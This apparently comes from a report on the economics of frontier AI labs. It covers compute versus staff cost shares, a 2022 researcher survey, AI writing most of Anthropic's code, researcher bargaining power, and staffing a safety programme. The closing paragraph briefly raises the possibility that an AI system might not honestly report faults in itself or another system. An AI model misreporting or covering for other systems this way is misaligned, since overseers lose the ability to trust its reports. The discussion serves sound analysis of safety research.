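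More recent figures come from company accounts. Epoch AI compiled the 2025 figures in the table below. Its numbers for Anthropic are based on press reports of the company's projections and do not separate staff from other costs. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that total operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The table excludes the $2 billion of this spent on matching employees' donations and uses Kabir's figure of $1.7 billion for employee compensation.

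| | Compute | Staff | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four models, 2020–2023 | 47–64%, plus 2–6% for energy | 29–49% | not counted |
| Zhipu, first half of 2025 | 62% | 23% | 15% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 57% | 15% | 27% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 70% | under 30% | included with staff |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | 64% | 11% | 25% |

The top row covers only model development, while the company figures also include serving customers, sales and offices. Counting only staff and research compute, staff made up 28% of the total at Zhipu, 25% at MiniMax and at most 41% at Anthropic in 2025. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development that year, according to Zitron, and $10.59 billion of it went to Microsoft, probably for training compute. Staff therefore made up at most about 45% of OpenAI's research and development spending. These shares are similar to or somewhat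 lower than those Cottier and colleagues found.

Staff probably account for a falling share of Anthropic's costs. Its compute and infrastructure costs more than quadrupled, according to Sacra, from $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $18.8 billion in the same months of 2026. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* also puts the growth in Anthropic's compute spending at about fourfold a year. Pay would have to grow as fast to keep its share. But the accounts probably understate the value of employees' stock. If the stock was worth three times its recorded cost, staff would account for about 22% of third-quarter costs, not 11%.

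Researchers can be essential to a developer even if their pay is a small share of its costs, just as an airline cannot fly without pilots, whose pay is a small part of its costs. The share is more useful for estimating what it would cost to keep people. A guarantor that already paid for all of Anthropic's compute could also pay its entire staff by spending about 17% more, or 40% more at the higher value of the stock, so retention pay would be a modest addition.

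### A survey from before ChatGPT

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 American AI researchers in June and July 2022 about what limited their work (*Compute Survey 2022*), and published the results in 2023 as *The Main Resource is the Human*. More respondents named talent than compute as important to a project's success, as a priority for extra funding, and as a limit on which projects they could pursue. They also cited lack of data more often than lack of compute as a reason for rejecting a project.

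Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a 2024 paper on the survey, which they say had more than 500 participants. They found few differences between universities and companies.

The survey is weak evidence about frontier developers today. It covered the whole field shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and Musser, the report's lead author, contrasted that field with "a few important but anomalous language models", which are the models frontier developers build. The respondents who used the most compute were also more worried about getting enough of it. A similar survey at OpenAI, where staff bargain privately for chips, might give the opposite result.

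### How much research AI already does

Some people expect AI systems to take over much of AI research soon. An AI that can code an experiment, read the results and choose what to try next can run a series of experiments with little help. Those experiments produce a better model, which then does the same work faster. A developer that reached this point might need far fewer researchers.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The code each engineer added per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. By the second quarter of 2026, it was eight times the 2024 level, though The Decoder considers the real gain in productivity unclear.

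An eightfold increase in code can produce a much smaller increase in research. If AI makes a share *a* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job speeds up by

1 ÷ (1 − *a* + *a*/*s*)

If researchers spend 40% of their time writing code and AI makes that part eight times faster, they finish their work only about 1.5 times as fast, because thinking, discussing and waiting for results take as long as before. If AI made 90% of the work eight times faster, they would finish it 4.7 times as fast. More code can also make programs longer without making them do more.

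Anthropic says its most senior staff still decide which problems are worth working on. According to The Decoder's summary of the June report, no AI system could yet design its own successor without people, although Anthropic thought this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

By November, Anthropic thought a large acceleration might be close. In a new passage of its prospectus, quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, the company says it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Meeting that definition, which comes from the safety rules Anthropic sets for itself, its Responsible Scaling Policy, would trigger extra rules. Although a company about to sell shares has a reason to make its technology sound powerful, this passage was in the list of risks,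 and investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus.

Having AI improve AI is also Anthropic's commercial strategy. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, this "closing the loop" is the core of the business plan, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do it. Lilian Weng's new job at OpenAI has the same aim.

### Will researchers keep their bargaining power?

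Some researchers already fear that their careers will not last. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, told Axios that even clients with a lot of equity often ask what would happen if their lucrative careers ended.

Researchers who fear that AI will soon end their high pay could be less willing to accept a sacrifice now. Suppose a researcher earns $2.5 million a year and a fall in the share price costs them $670,000 a year for three years, or about $2 million. If they expect to earn at the old rate for 20 years, they lose 4% of their future pay. If they expect AI to end the premium after three years and leave them earning $300,000 a year for the other 17, they lose 16%. In the second case, they have much more reason to take a rival's offer while they can still get one.

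Automation could make the departure of a developer's present researchers less harmful. If AI made each researcher five times as productive, 100 people could do what 500 do today. The AI would also leave behind code and records of its experiments, so less of the lab's knowledge would exist only in people's heads. Because AI systems doing research run on chips, whoever guaranteed a developer's compute would also provide much of its research workforce.

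That would let a developer maintain its present pace with fewer people, but its rivals would get faster. A rival that kept all 500 researchers would do five times as much work as before. The smaller lab could keep up only if extra people added little, for instance because both labs had more good ideas than chips to test them.

The remaining researchers might also become more valuable. In the example where AI speeds up 90% of the work, the part people still do grows from 10% of the total time to almost half, so a good decision-maker saves more time. Bad decisions also cost more. In a lab that spends $20 billion a year on research compute, each of 500 researchers directs $40 million of it on average. If 50 people direct it all, each is responsible for $400 million, and someone who wastes 1% less than a colleague saves $4 million a year, so rivals would have good reason to bid for such people.

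Access to the best internal models would matter even more than it does now. Suppose the leading lab's model makes its researchers five times as productive, while another lab's model, six months older, makes its researchers only three times as productive. Researchers who wanted to accomplish as much as possible would want to join the leader, and the other lab would fall further behind. A lab that stopped building better models would face this problem, but one that kept building them and only withheld them from customers might not.

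The evidence from 2026 fits a mixture of the two effects. AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic, but people were still choosing which problems to work on in mid-2026. For the next year or two, a developer will therefore probably depend less on the average researcher and more on the few who set the direction. If AI also learns to choose problems well, even those few could lose their bargaining power, possibly before their current shares fully vest.

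### Staffing a frontier lab and staffing a safety programme

To stay at the frontier, a developer has to protect its unpublished methods and quickly replace any specialist in large training runs who leaves.

A programme centred on safety would need fewer of these specialists. It could recruit from universities, public bodies and smaller companies, where researchers can learn to test models and study their inner workings without running the largest training jobs. Leaks would often do less harm, too. If a researcher left for a rival and taught it a better way to control its models, that would still advance the developer's safety aim.

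The programme would still depend on a core of frontier specialists, because safety researchers need advanced models to study. If it took its models from another company, it would need only a few people who could modify and run them. If it trained its own, it would need almost the same pre-training and infrastructure teams as its rivals, and losing one of those teams would do almost as much damage. No frontier developer has made this change, so any estimate of how many specialists the programme would need is a guess.

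AI may also replace people more slowly in safety research than in other work. Software can check whether a new training method improves a test score. It is much harder to check whether an AI system has honestly reported faults in itself or another system, and a developer would be unwise to leave that check entirely to the systems it is testing. A safety research programme could lose many of the people who write its code and still function, but it would need to keep experienced researchers who can tell when a reassuring result is wrong.
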